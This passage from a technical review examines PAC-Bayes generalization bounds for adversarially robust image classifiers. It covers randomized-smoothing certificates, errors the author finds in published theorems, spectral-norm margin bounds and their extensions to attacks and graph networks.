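$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(Q)\le\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\big(\hat L_\varepsilon(Q),\,c\big),$$

where $c$ is the same budget as in the clean case, $\hat L_\varepsilon(Q)$ is the average surrogate loss over the training examples and over $W\sim Q$, and $R_{\mathrm{rob}}(Q)$ is the robust risk of the smoothed Gibbs classifier. The maximum over perturbations has disappeared. What remains is a pair of averages, one over weights and one over input noise, and sampling can handle both.

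The attack radius matters only in the test for robustness. An image passes at radius $\varepsilon$ if its winning class has probability at least $\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)$. With $\sigma=0.5$, this threshold is 0.69 at radius 0.25, 0.84 at radius 0.5 and 0.977 at radius 1. An image that the network classifies correctly on 95% of noisy copies therefore passes at radius 0.5 but fails at radius 1.

### Three layers of confidence

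To estimate $\hat L_\varepsilon(Q)$, Mustafa and colleagues draw $m$ networks from $Q$ and run Cohen's procedure for each of them on each of the $n$ training images. A pair of a network and an image counts as a failure if the procedure abstains, finds the wrong class or certifies too small a radius. Let $\hat v$ be the share of failures among the $mn$ pairs. This number can be too low for three reasons, each of which calls for its own correction:

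1. **Input noise.** Each pair has a chance of up to $\alpha$ of receiving a certificate that it doesn't deserve. With probability at least $1-\delta''$, the true surrogate loss of the sampled networks is at most
$$v_1=\hat v+\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)\ln(1/\delta'')}{mn}}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta'')}{3mn}.$$
2. **Weight draws.** The $m$ networks may be better than the average draw from $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta'$, the loss over the whole posterior is at most $v_2=\mathrm{kl}^{-1}(v_1,\ln(2/\delta')/m)$.
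3. **Training data.** The training images may be easier than new ones, and the posterior has adapted to them. The PAC-Bayes theorem turns $v_2$ into the final bound, which fails with probability at most $\delta$.

In the experiments, $m=300$, $N=10{,}000$, $\alpha=0.001$ and each $\delta$ is 0.01, so the final bound holds with probability at least 97%. Part of the training data is used for the prior, which leaves 15,000 images for the bound on CIFAR-10 and 30,000 on MNIST.

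Suppose 40% of the pairs fail on CIFAR-10. Allowing for input noise raises this to 40.1%, and allowing for the weight draws raises it to about 49.5%. With a budget of 0.01 in the last step, the final bound would be 57%. The largest correction, for the weight draws, comes from having only 300 networks and is unrelated to generalization or attacks.

### Two discrepancies in the printed theorem

The formulas above differ in two places from the theorem in the main text of the 2024 paper. In one, the theorem omits the additive $\alpha$ and keeps only the two small terms after it, which total about 0.00005 on CIFAR-10. Those terms only limit how far the share of false certificates can rise above its expected value, which can be as high as $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ is needed too. The appendix's restatement includes it, as does the theorem in the 2023 workshop version by Mustafa and colleagues. The omission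 is harmless because it lowers the estimated training error by only 0.001, too little to see on a graph.

The other, more important difference is in the correction for the weight draws. The formula above divides $\ln(2/\delta')$ by $m$, the number of networks, but the theorem in the 2024 main text and the workshop theorem both divide it by $n$, the number of images. Both appendices restate the theorem with $m$, although the lemma they cite, which concerns $m$ coin flips, also has $n$ in its denominator.

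The correct divisor is $m$, because every image is tested on the same $m$ networks. For example, if half of the posterior's draws are robust on every image and the other half on none, a single draw gives an estimated error of 0 or 1. Testing more images does not bring that estimate closer to the true value of one half.

This correction originates in *(Not) Bounding the True Error* (Langford and Caruana, 2001), which uses a different sampling scheme. The paper estimates the training error of a stochastic network by repeatedly drawing a random network and testing it on a random training example. Its bound divides by the number of evaluations, which are independent because each uses a fresh network. When evaluations share networks, the same reasoning gives a divisor of $m$, because only the $m$ network averages are independent of one another.

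The choice of divisor changes the corrected training error considerably. These values use $\delta'=0.01$ and leave out the small allowance for input noise:

| Measured failure rate | Dividing by $n=15{,}000$ | Dividing by $m=300$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.108 | 0.166 |
| 0.20 | 0.211 | 0.282 |
| 0.40 | 0.413 | 0.494 |
| 0.60 | 0.613 | 0.689 |

With only 100 networks, a failure rate of 0.40 would become 0.56.

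The published text does not make clear which divisor produced the plotted bounds. The bounds stand if it was $m$, but if it was $n$, valid bounds would be roughly 0.06 to 0.08 higher over this range, before the data correction. Mustafa and colleagues write that their bounds "barely exceed the test certificates", which fits $n$ somewhat better, since with $m$ the bound would be at least 0.09 above a training failure rate of 0.40 even if the KL term were zero. But the remark is too imprecise to settle the question. Either way, the bounds would probably remain informative wherever they are well below 0.9, the robust risk of a constant guess.

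Sampling random pairs of a network and an image, as Langford and Caruana did, would remove the problem. With 10,000 pairs, an observed failure rate of 0.40 gives an upper bound of only 0.416, and the number of forward passes falls from about 45 billion to about 100 million.

### Training against the bound

To find a posterior with a low bound, Mustafa and colleagues minimize a quadratic relaxation of the kl inverse. If $\hat L$ is the training loss and $B=(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta))/(2n)$ is half the budget, the relaxation is

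$$\Big(\sqrt{\hat L+B}+\sqrt B\Big)^2.$$

At zero training loss and a budget of 0.01, this bound gives 0.02, compared with 0.01 for the kl inverse and 0.07 for the square-root form. It is therefore fairly tight when the training loss is low. It is also easy to differentiate.

Each training step draws one set of weights from the current posterior. It then runs ten steps of PGD on each image in the batch to find an adversarial perturbation against the smoothed network, approximated by averaging the network's outputs over four noisy copies of the image. Finally, it updates the weights on noisy copies of the perturbed images, using the cross-entropy loss in place of the 0-1 loss. The certificate comes entirely from the separate sampling procedure after training.

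The training objective also multiplies the KL term by 0.1, which lets the posterior move further from the prior than minimizing the bound would. Dropping the KL term altogether lowered the training error but made the final certificates on CIFAR-10 vacuous.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The MNIST network has two convolutional and two fully connected layers, with about 4.8 million parameters. The CIFAR-10 network has 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers, with about 41 million parameters. In the main experiments, both use $\sigma=0.5$ and a training attack of radius 1. Training and certifying the CIFAR-10 network took about 30 hours on eight A100 graphics cards.

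Mustafa and colleagues publish the results as curves of certified error against attack radius, with no table of bounds and no values for the KL terms. In the 2023 version, the curves run from radius 0 to 1.4, just short of the sampling ceiling of 1.6. They report non-vacuous bounds on both datasets. Their more informative finding is that the gap between the training certificate and the bound was about the same for both networks, although one has more than eight times as many parameters. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound, and the KL term evidently did not grow in proportion to that number.

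Adversarial training lowered the certified training error without noticeably widening the gap to the bound. The authors had expected the gap to grow because resisting attacks makes the network's task harder. But the benefit depends on the attack radius. On CIFAR-10, at attack radii below about 0.2, networks trained against stronger attacks had worse bounds than those trained against weaker ones.

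The noise level involves a similar trade-off. Reducing $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 0.25 improved the bounds at small radii but made them collapse from a radius of about 0.7 onwards. At $\sigma=0.25$, an image needs a class probability of at least 0.997 to pass at radius 0.7, and none can pass beyond 0.8. A larger sample of noisy copies would raise this limit, but only slowly.

Mustafa and colleagues also had to train the prior, using 70% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 50% of the MNIST images to find its mean. Without this step, the gap on MNIST was much larger, and on CIFAR-10 the posterior did no better than random guessing. Without dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the prior fit its training data too closely, and its training error approached zero while the posterior's stayed near 50%. A dropout rate of 20% gave the best bounds.

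A rough calculation suggests that the posterior can move very little. On CIFAR-10, the best prior variances were around 0.01 per weight. If the posterior keeps that variance, a KL term of 1,500, which uses up a budget of 0.1 on 15,000 images, allows the mean weights to move a total distance of about 5.5. Over 41 million weights, this is less than 0.001 per weight, compared with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Most of what the final classifier has learned must then come from the prior. García-Pérez and colleagues see this situation as little more than a complicated train-test split. The images used for the bound are a valid test set for the smoothed network at the prior's mean. If 40% of them failed certification there, the upper limit on its robust risk would be about 0.41, with no KL term and no weight draws.

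The prior's variance and dropout rate were chosen by comparing bounds, although the prior must not depend on the data used to compute the bound. This fault is minor, because correcting for all 48 combinations of the six variances and eight dropout rates compared would add less than 0.0003 to the CIFAR-10 budget.

### Networks without smoothing

To test whether smoothing was necessary, Mustafa and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks without input noise. They first tried to certify these networks by adding smoothing with $\sigma=0.25$ after training. Networks with ordinary training did not obtain reasonable certificates, which is to be expected because they had not been trained to classify noisy images consistently.

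A network without a certificate might still be robust, so they also attacked the unsmoothed networks with PGD. The error under attack was consistently higher than the certified error of the smoothed networks. The attack gives a lower bound on the unsmoothed networks' robust error on the training images, and the certificate gives an upper bound on that of the smoothed networks, so the smoothed networks were more robust on those images, up to sampling error.

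The result mainly shows that smoothing during training and prediction beat the authors' own adversarial training without smoothing. The authors take it as evidence that it is hard to make a large share of a posterior robust without smoothing. But they describe the attacked networks as deterministic, and testing single networks provides little evidence about the effect of weight noise.

### Weight noise in a linear model

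Mustafa and colleagues support the same claim with a theoretical result, their Proposition 1. It concerns the linear model from the discussion of worst-case losses, where an attacker of radius $\varepsilon$ raises the loss to $\phi(\varepsilon\|w\|-y\,w\cdot x)$, with $\phi(t)=\max(0,t)$. The proposition states that Gaussian weight noise $u$ raises the expected worst-case loss to at least

$$\phi\big(\varepsilon\|w\|-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\Gamma\big)\quad\text{for some }\Gamma>0.$$

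The proof is short. Noise vectors $u$ and $-u$ are equally likely, and by the triangle inequality $\|w+u\|+\|w-u\|\ge2\|w\|$, with equality only if $u$ is parallel to $w$ and no longer than it. In two or more dimensions, the expected length of the noisy weight vector is therefore greater than $\|w\|$, and we can take $\Gamma$ to be the difference. The noise doesn't change the expected value of $w\cdot x$. Since $\phi$ is convex, the average loss is at least the loss at the average argument, and the latter is the expression above.

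The published proof gives an explicit formula for $\Gamma$ and assumes at least six dimensions. But the formula contains the constant $\sqrt{6(d-1)^2/(d(d+5))}-2$, which is positive only for $d \ge 16$. The proof also applies an inequality for positive numbers to a quantity that can be negative. The simpler argument still proves the conclusion, but the formula is unreliable.

Proposition 1 does not imply that weight noise always raises robust risk when risk is measured by classification error. The loss $\phi$ grows with the length of the weights, while the 0-1 error of a linear classifier depends only on their direction. If the mean classifier already fails under attack on some example, noise can only lower the Gibbs classifier's 0-1 loss there, because some draws of the weights may withstand the attack.

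Smoothing also doesn't help in the linear case. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a two-class linear classifier leaves it unchanged, and that its certified radius is exactly the distance from the input to the decision boundary. Mustafa and colleagues correctly argue that smoothing limits how fast a network's output can change, whatever the size of its weights, because $\Phi^{-1}$ of a class probability changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. But in a linear model, random weights tilt the boundary, and smoothing doesn't correct the tilt. Any benefit for deep networks must come from their nonlinearity and from training with noise, so the case for smoothing depends on the experiments.

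### What the guarantee covers

The bound applies to a smoothed Gibbs classifier that returns the exact most likely class under input noise for each draw of weights. It does not apply to the network at the centre of the posterior, and for a majority vote the guarantee is weaker by a factor of two.

In practice, a user also has to estimate the most likely class by sampling. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues may abstain, and it returns a class other than the smoothed classifier's true output with probability at most $\alpha$. On ImageNet with $\sigma=0.25$ and $\alpha=0.001$, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make it abstain more often by pushing the two leading classes close to a tie, even with a perturbation inside the certified radius. The population bound does not count these abstentions as errors.

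The perturbation set is an $\ell_2$ ball of fixed radius. To cover the common CIFAR-10 setting of $8/255$ per pixel, the ball would need a radius of $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74$. This exceeds the ceiling of 1.60, so the procedure could not certify any image in that setting. An $\ell_2$ radius of 1 covers changes of up to about $4.6/255$ per pixel.

These conversions assume that pixel values run from 0 to 1. Mustafa and colleagues standardize their data by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, but they do not say whether they measure the attack radius before or after this step. MNIST pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.31, so a radius of 1 on standardized images would be only about 0.31 on the original scale.

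Each point on the published curves is a bound that holds individually with 97% confidence. Choosing a radius after seeing the curve requires a slightly weaker bound that holds simultaneously at all candidate radii.

### Later bounds for smoothed classifiers

Two papers from 2025 instead combine PAC-Bayes with smoothing through margins and the spectral norms of the weight matrices. The main theorem of *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* bounds the vote's error under perturbations within a certified radius that differs from input to input. By construction, the prediction cannot change within that radius, so the error under these perturbations equals the clean error. An input on which the vote is almost tied has a radius near zero, yet it counts as a success if the prediction is right. The theorem therefore combines a bound on clean error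 with a certificate for each input, but does not bound robust risk at a radius fixed in advance.

The paper's radius is also smaller than necessary. With $\sigma=0.5$ and class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, its formula gives 0.51, while the formula from Cohen and colleagues gives 0.64. The larger radius applies to this vote too, because their theorem allows a random base classifier. On four image datasets, penalizing large spectral norms during training modestly increased the certified radius.

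*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) bounds the clean error of a smoothed classifier on its worst class. A classifier with ten equally common classes could have an overall error of only 10% and still be wrong on every example of one class. The bound uses the largest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier mistakes each class for another. Its complexity term divides by the number of training examples in the smallest class, so the bound is weakest when one class is rare.

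Both papers state their bounds only up to an unspecified constant and report certified accuracy on test images rather than a value for the bound.

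## Spectral-norm bounds for a single deterministic network

The bounds so far certify a Gibbs classifier or a vote, but not a single network with fixed weights, because its KL term would be infinite. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) avoids this by adding noise to the weights only in the proof. If the noise barely changes the network's outputs, the guarantee for the noisy network carries over to the fixed one. The resulting bound is a formula in the norms of the weight matrices. Using the network requires neither random weights nor the input noise of randomized smoothing. However, the bound is far above 1 for real networks.

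### Moving the guarantee to fixed weights

A network with weights $w$ gives each class $j$ a score $f_w(x)[j]$. Its margin on an example is the lead of the correct class,

$$M_w(x,y)=f_w(x)[y]-\max_{j\ne y}f_w(x)[j].$$

Let $L_\gamma(w)$ be the probability that the margin on a fresh example is at most $\gamma$, and let $\hat L_\gamma(w)$ be the fraction of training examples whose margin is at most $\gamma$. Then $L_0(w)$ is the clean risk, with ties counted as errors.

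Now add random noise $u$ to the weights. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes every class score by less than $\gamma/4$ on every possible input. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that, for a $\gamma$ fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all $w$ at once,

$$L_0(w)\le\hat L_\gamma(w)+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln(6n/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

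The proof keeps only the noise draws that change every score by less than $\gamma/4$. Since these draws have at least half the probability, this at most doubles the KL term, apart from a small constant. Each remaining draw changes the difference between any two class scores by less than $\gamma/2$. If the fixed network is wrong on a new input, its margin there is at most 0, so the noisy network's margin is below $\gamma/2$. The fixed network's risk is therefore at most the noisy network's margin loss at level $\gamma/2$, which the PAC-Bayes theorem bounds in terms of the same loss on the training set and the KL term. If a noisy network has a margin of at most $\gamma/2$ on a training example, the fixed network's margin there is below $\gamma$, so this training loss is at most $\hat L_\gamma(w)$.

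### Spectral complexity

We next determine how much noise a ReLU network tolerates. The network has $d$ weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_d$ and at most $h$ units per layer, and its inputs have Euclidean length at most $B$. The spectral norm $\|W_i\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $W_i$ can stretch a vector.

If noise $U_i$ enters layer $i$, the output of that layer changes by at most $\|U_i\|_2$ times the length of its input, and the later layers can stretch this change further. The final effect is at most $B\prod_j\|W_j\|_2\cdot\|U_i\|_2/\|W_i\|_2$. Summing over layers, and allowing a factor $e$ because the noise also alters the later layers, gives

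$$\|f_{w+u}(x)-f_w(x)\|\le eB\Big(\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|_2\Big)\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\|U_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_2},$$

provided that $\|U_i\|_2\le\|W_i\|_2/d$ in every layer. For three layers of spectral norm 2, inputs of length 1 and noise of 1% in each layer, the scores move by at most $e\cdot8\cdot0.03\approx0.65$.

Neyshabur and colleagues use independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every weight. With probability at least one half, the noise in every layer has a spectral norm of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2h\ln(4dh)}$. They make $\sigma$ as large as the limit of $\gamma/4$ permits and use a prior centred at zero with the same variance, so the KL term is at most $\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Large weights increase this bound on the KL term because they lie further from the prior and because they amplify the noise, which forces $\sigma$ down.

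This $\sigma$ depends on the trained weights, but the prior must not, so the proof fixes a grid of possible values in advance and divides $\delta$ among them. A single number is enough to index the grid because the proof can assume that all layers have the same spectral norm. This assumption is safe because a ReLU network computes the same function if one layer's weights are doubled and another's halved.

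The result is

$$L_0(w)\le\hat L_\gamma(w)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2d^2h\ln(dh)\,\Phi(w)+\ln(dn/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}}\right),\qquad \Phi(w)=\sum_{i=1}^d\Big(\frac{\|W_i\|_F}{\|W_i\|_2}\Big)^2\cdot\Big(\prod_{j=1}^d\|W_j\|_2\Big)^2.$$

$\Phi$ is the spectral complexity. The Frobenius norm $\|W_i\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and its squared ratio to the spectral norm is roughly the number of directions in which the matrix stretches strongly. The product of the spectral norms is an upper bound, often a loose one, on the network's global Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change with the input. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) interprets the product as the constant itself. The product can grow exponentially with depth. Ten layers of spectral norm 2 contribute a factor of $2^{20}$, about a million,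 to $\Phi$, while ten layers of norm 1 contribute a factor of 1.

Spectral complexity is only meaningful relative to the margin. Multiplying the last layer by 10 multiplies $\Phi$ by 100 and every margin by 10, so $\Phi/\gamma^2$ stays the same if $\gamma$ grows with the margins.

The bound is vacuous even in a favourable example. Suppose a network has three layers of 1,000 units, each squared norm ratio is only 10, and $B\prod\|W_i\|_2/\gamma=1$, about the best possible value. With the constants from the proof and 60,000 training images, the second term is about 770. Reducing it to 1 would take about 36 billion images. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the numerical bounds of Dziugaite and Roy are much tighter. They also calculate that, in the same favourable case, their bound improves on a parameter-counting bound only if the squared norm ratios are well below $h/d$, which rules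 out unstructured random matrices.

### Why an attack breaks the argument

Changing the weights does not change a clean input, but it can change the worst-case perturbation and therefore the attacked input.

Suppose, for example, that an attacker can apply only two perturbations to an image, $a$ and $b$. Under $a$, the correct class scores 3.00 and the top wrong class scores 2.00. Under $b$, the scores are 13.01 and 12.00. The attacker chooses $a$ because the correct class leads by 1.00 there and by 1.01 under $b$. A slight change in the weights then raises the correct class's score under $a$ to 3.02, so the attacker switches to $b$. Both scores at the attacked input jump by about 10, although no score at a fixed input has changed by more than 0.02. The condition that scores move by less than $\gamma/4$ therefore fails, however small the noise.

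Khim and Loh (2019) met a similar obstacle outside PAC-Bayes. In *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, they replace a classifier with a transformed function whose ordinary loss equals the original's worst-case loss. For linear classifiers this function has an exact formula, and the attack adds only a term of order $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$ to the complexity part of the bound. For deep networks they bound a substitute in which the attacker may choose a different perturbation for every path through the network. No real attacker can do this, so the substitute overstates the risk, and its training loss is higher too.

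### A bound that needs steep gradients

In *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) kept the original argument and added an assumption that prevents small changes in the weights from causing large changes in the attacked input. Their simplest case is the fast gradient method, a one-step attack that adds $\varepsilon g/\|g\|$ to the input, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

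Dividing by $\|g\|$ makes the attack unstable when the gradient is nearly zero. If a small change in the weights turns a gradient of 0.001 into −0.001, the attack reverses direction and its perturbation moves by $2\varepsilon$. Farnia and colleagues therefore assume that the gradient has length at least $\kappa>0$ for every label and at every point within $\varepsilon$ of a possible input. Normalizing two such gradients multiplies the distance between them by at most $1/\kappa$, so the perturbation moves by at most $\varepsilon/\kappa$ times the change in the gradient.

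In their bound, $B+\varepsilon$ replaces $B$, and a factor of $(1+C)^2$ multiplies the spectral complexity, where

$$C=\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|_2\Big)\sum_{i=1}^d\prod_{j=1}^i\|W_j\|_2.$$

As $\kappa$ approaches zero, $C$ and the bound go to infinity. For ten layers of spectral norm 1 with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\kappa=0.1$, $C$ is 100, so the complexity term is about 100 times its clean value. If the spectral norms are 2 and the other values stay the same, $C$ is about 21 million.

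The assumption is least plausible for images that the network classifies correctly and with confidence, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero there. A well-fitted training image can therefore have a tiny $\kappa$. Farnia and colleagues plotted gradient lengths at the training images for networks with limited spectral norms and concluded that the assumption seemed to hold there. The theorem also needs it to hold at new images and around the training images, which the plot doesn't cover.

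The theorem also requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLU, and it covers only the named attack. Farnia and colleagues prove similar bounds for an iterative gradient attack and for one that replaces the fixed radius with a penalty on the size of the perturbation. The bound for the penalty attack does not contain $\kappa$, but it requires a penalty strong enough to outweigh the curvature of the loss.

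### The smallest margin moves slowly

In the example with perturbations $a$ and $b$, the scores at the attacked input jumped by 10, but the smallest lead moved only from 1.00 to 1.01. Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, built their proof on this fact by tracking the robust margin instead of the scores at the worst input.

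Their key lemma applies to any continuous function $g_w(x')$ with a single number as output. Suppose that changing the weights from $w$ to $w'$ changes $g$ by at most $c$ at every point of the ball $B(x)$. Let $m_w$ be the minimum of $g_w$ over the ball and $x_w$ a point where it occurs. Then

$$m_{w'}\le g_{w'}(x_w)\le g_w(x_w)+c=m_w+c.$$

Swapping $w$ and $w'$ gives $m_w\le m_{w'}+c$, so the two minima differ by at most $c$. This holds even if the minimizing points are far apart, because each step compares the two functions at a single point.

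For a fixed input $x'$, the earlier perturbation bound limits the change in the lead of class $i$ over class $j$ to $2e\|x'\|\prod_l\|W_l\|_2\sum_l\|U_l\|_2/\|W_l\|_2$. Every point in the ball has length at most $B+\varepsilon$, so the smallest lead over the ball changes by at most

$$2e(B+\varepsilon)\Big(\prod_{l=1}^d\|W_l\|_2\Big)\sum_{l=1}^d\frac{\|U_l\|_2}{\|W_l\|_2}.$$

This is the clean result with $B+\varepsilon$ in place of $B$. The robust margin is the minimum of these smallest leads over the rival classes, so it obeys the same limit. The rest of Neyshabur's proof needs only that margins change by less than $\gamma/2$. Let $\hat R_\gamma(w)$ be the share of training examples whose robust margin is at most $\gamma$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $w$ at once,

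$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(w)\le\hat R_\gamma(w)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2d^2h\ln(dh)\,\Phi(w)+\ln(dn/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}}\right).$$

The theorem needs no assumption about gradients and covers every attack in the ball. The attack's explicit contribution to the bound is small. Farnia and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 5% of the average image norm in most of their experiments, and since $B$ is at least that average, $B+\varepsilon$ exceeds $B$ by at most 5%. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks on $N$ pixels, where $B$ is the largest pixel value, Xiao and colleagues multiply $B+\varepsilon$ by $\sqrt N$. The clean bound needs the same factor, so an attack of size $8/255$ on pixels between 0 and 1 raises the complexity term by about 3%.

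The first term is still hard to compute. An attack on the training images gives too low a value, as it does for the Gibbs classifier. A valid value requires a verifier that proves margins above $\gamma$, which is a stronger condition than robustness, but the verifier needs to run on only one network.

### Does spectral complexity explain the larger gap?

Earlier robust bounds contained extra terms such as $C$, which suggested that these terms might account for the large robust generalization gaps seen in practice. Xiao and colleagues prove that the terms are unnecessary. They propose instead that adversarial training produces weights with a higher spectral complexity relative to the margin, and that this likely contributes to the difference. They trained VGG-19, a 19-layer image network, with and without attacks. The ratios in this table follow from their figures:

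| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean generalization gap | 1.13% | 9.21% | 23.61% |
| Robust generalization gap | 9.67% | 51.41% | 78.82% |
| Robust gap ÷ clean gap | 8.6 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Clean bound | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 3.41 × 10¹¹ |
| Robust bound | 3.23 × 10⁴ | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ | 1.66 × 10¹³ |
| Robust bound ÷ clean bound | 2.4 | 45 | 49 |

All six bounds are vacuous by at least four orders of magnitude. Xiao and colleagues list this as their main limitation and say that finding smaller norm-based bounds is an open problem in the clean setting too. They give no value for Farnia's bound.

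The bounds could still track the gaps in relative terms. On each dataset, the robust network has both the larger gap and the larger bound, as the proposal predicts. The sizes of the increases are harder to interpret. The ratio of the gaps falls from MNIST to CIFAR-100 while the ratio of the bounds rises, but a gap can't exceed 100%, which limits the ratio of the gaps on CIFAR-100 to about 4. The increases in the gap are 8.5, 42 and 55 percentage points, in the same order as the ratios of the bounds.

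Comparisons across datasets are less favourable and show that the bound does not explain generalization. The robust MNIST network and the clean CIFAR-10 network have nearly the same gap, 9.67% and 9.21%, but the bound for the CIFAR-10 network is about 41,000 times larger. The clean CIFAR-100 network has less than half the gap of the robust CIFAR-10 network but a bound nearly six times larger.

Depth makes the bound very sensitive to small changes in the weights. If the margin and the squared norm ratios stayed the same, a 22% increase in every layer's spectral norm would be enough to raise the bound 45-fold over 19 layers. The table doesn't report the spectral complexity and the margin separately, so it can't show how much each contributed.

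Farnia and colleagues tested this more directly by deliberately changing the spectral norms. They trained AlexNet, an older image network, on CIFAR-10 with and without a cap on each layer's spectral norm. Under fast-gradient training, the cap lowered accuracy under attack from 98% to 93% on the training set and raised it from 54% to 63% on the test set, so the gap shrank from 44 to 30 points. Under ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 100% on the training set and 79% on the test set. They report that the cap tightened the bounds by a factor of about 100,000 for gradient-based adversarial training and 100 for ordinary training.

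Spectral norms therefore seem to affect robust generalization, but the bound greatly exaggerates the effect. In the ordinary runs, the bound fell a hundredfold and the gap did not change. The robust improvement may also have a simpler cause than reduced capacity, since a network with small spectral norms is less sensitive to any change in its input.

### Other attacks and architectures

Xiao and colleagues extend the key lemma from balls to any set of permitted inputs by replacing $B+\varepsilon$ with $D$, the greatest length an attacked input can have. A rotation that only rearranges an image's pixels leaves its length unchanged, so the complexity term for such attacks is the same as for clean data.

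The strength of the attack appears mainly in $\hat R_\gamma$ rather than in the complexity term. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may substitute any image, $D$ is $\sqrt N$, which is also the largest length that a clean image can have. The bound on the gap is then no larger than for clean data, although the attacker can defeat any classifier that doesn't always give the same answer. The gap can stay small because robust error is just as high on the training set.

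For residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input, Xiao and colleagues replace $\|W_i\|_2$ in the spectral complexity with $\|W_i\|_2+1$. Ten layers of spectral norm 1 then contribute a factor of $4^{10}$, about a million, instead of 1. Their published proof has a gap because it relies on the clean argument, which rescales all layers to the same spectral norm, and rescaling a layer in a residual network changes the function. Farnia and colleagues have the same problem with smooth activations. They assume that the layers' norms stay within a factor $M$ of their geometric mean, and their bound gains an extra term of about $d\ln(dn\ln M/\delta)$. A similar repair should work for residual networks, and the added term would be negligible next to $\Phi$.

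Sun and Lin (2024), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network*, extend the approach to networks that classify whole graphs, such as molecules. Each layer mixes the features of neighbouring nodes by multiplying them by a diffusion matrix, then applies weights. In a graph convolutional network, normalization keeps the spectral norm of the diffusion matrix at 1 or below, so mixing never amplifies a perturbation. Their bound has the same form as that of Xiao and colleagues, with $B$ and $\varepsilon$ measured per node. It avoids the factor of $q^{(d-1)/2}$ in an earlier clean bound, where $q$ is the largest number of neighbours. For ten neighbours and five layers, that factor is 100. The bound for the broader class of message-passing networks still contains a power of the diffusion matrix's spectral norm.

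Sun and Lin conclude that attacks on edges have little effect on the generalization gap, since the normalized matrix has a norm of at most 1 whichever edges the attacker adds or removes. Edge attacks can still be harmful, as can attacks that may substitute any image. They can cause many errors on the training graphs, and Sun and Lin recommend concentrating on those errors.

Their definition of the robust margin uses the output of an attack algorithm, and that output depends on the weights. The key lemma, however, requires the set of permitted inputs to stay the same when the weights change. The argument therefore holds for the full perturbation set but may not hold for the few examples that a particular attack finds.

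### Noise that is not the same in every direction

Independent noise of equal size is convenient but wasteful, because a network tolerates more noise in some directions than in others. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* reduces the noise only in the sensitive directions. A network with $K$ classes has only $K$ output scores, so to a first approximation its output on a given graph responds to at most $K$ directions of change in each weight matrix. In the other directions the noise stays at the prior's level, so its variance there adds nothing to the KL term. The number of classes then replaces the width as the leading dimension factor. With 512 hidden units and 10 classes, this would reduce the complexity term about sevenfold if nothing else changed, which is a small gain for bounds as large as those in the table.

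Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, instead keep the variance of every weight at $\sigma^2$ and allow the noise in different weights to be correlated. Let $R_l$ be the correlation matrix of all the noise in layer $l$, and let $R_l^c=\mathbb E[U_l^\top U_l]/\sigma^2$ and $R_l^r=\mathbb E[U_lU_l^\top]/\sigma^2$ describe correlations between columns and between rows. Their complexity term is of order

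$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2c^2\,\Phi(w)\Big(\sum_l\big(\|R_l^c\|_2^{1/2}+\|R_l^r\|_2^{1/2}\big)\Big)^2-\sum_l\ln\det R_l+\ln(dn/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\Phi$ is the spectral complexity defined above. They present this as an improved bound, but correlations can't lower it. The determinant of a correlation matrix is at most 1, with equality only when there are no correlations, so $-\ln\det R_l$ is never negative. For a layer with $h$ inputs and $h$ outputs, the $h$ eigenvalues of $R_l^c$ sum to $h^2$, so the largest is at least $h$, the value for independent noise. The same holds for $R_l^r$. Since the analyst is free to choose the noise, independent noise is the best choice within this formula. The theorem's practical role is to motivate S²O, a training method that penalizes correlations.

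### The uniform-convergence objection

These theorems hold for all weights at once, and their complexity term depends on the data only through the trained weights. They therefore cover every classifier that training might produce, which makes them uniform-convergence bounds. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) proves that deterministic PAC-Bayes bounds with an added term for the change in loss under weight noise imply uniform convergence over the classifiers that the training algorithm produces on typical datasets. Deriving these bounds through PAC-Bayes therefore doesn't avoid the general weaknesses of uniform-convergence bounds.

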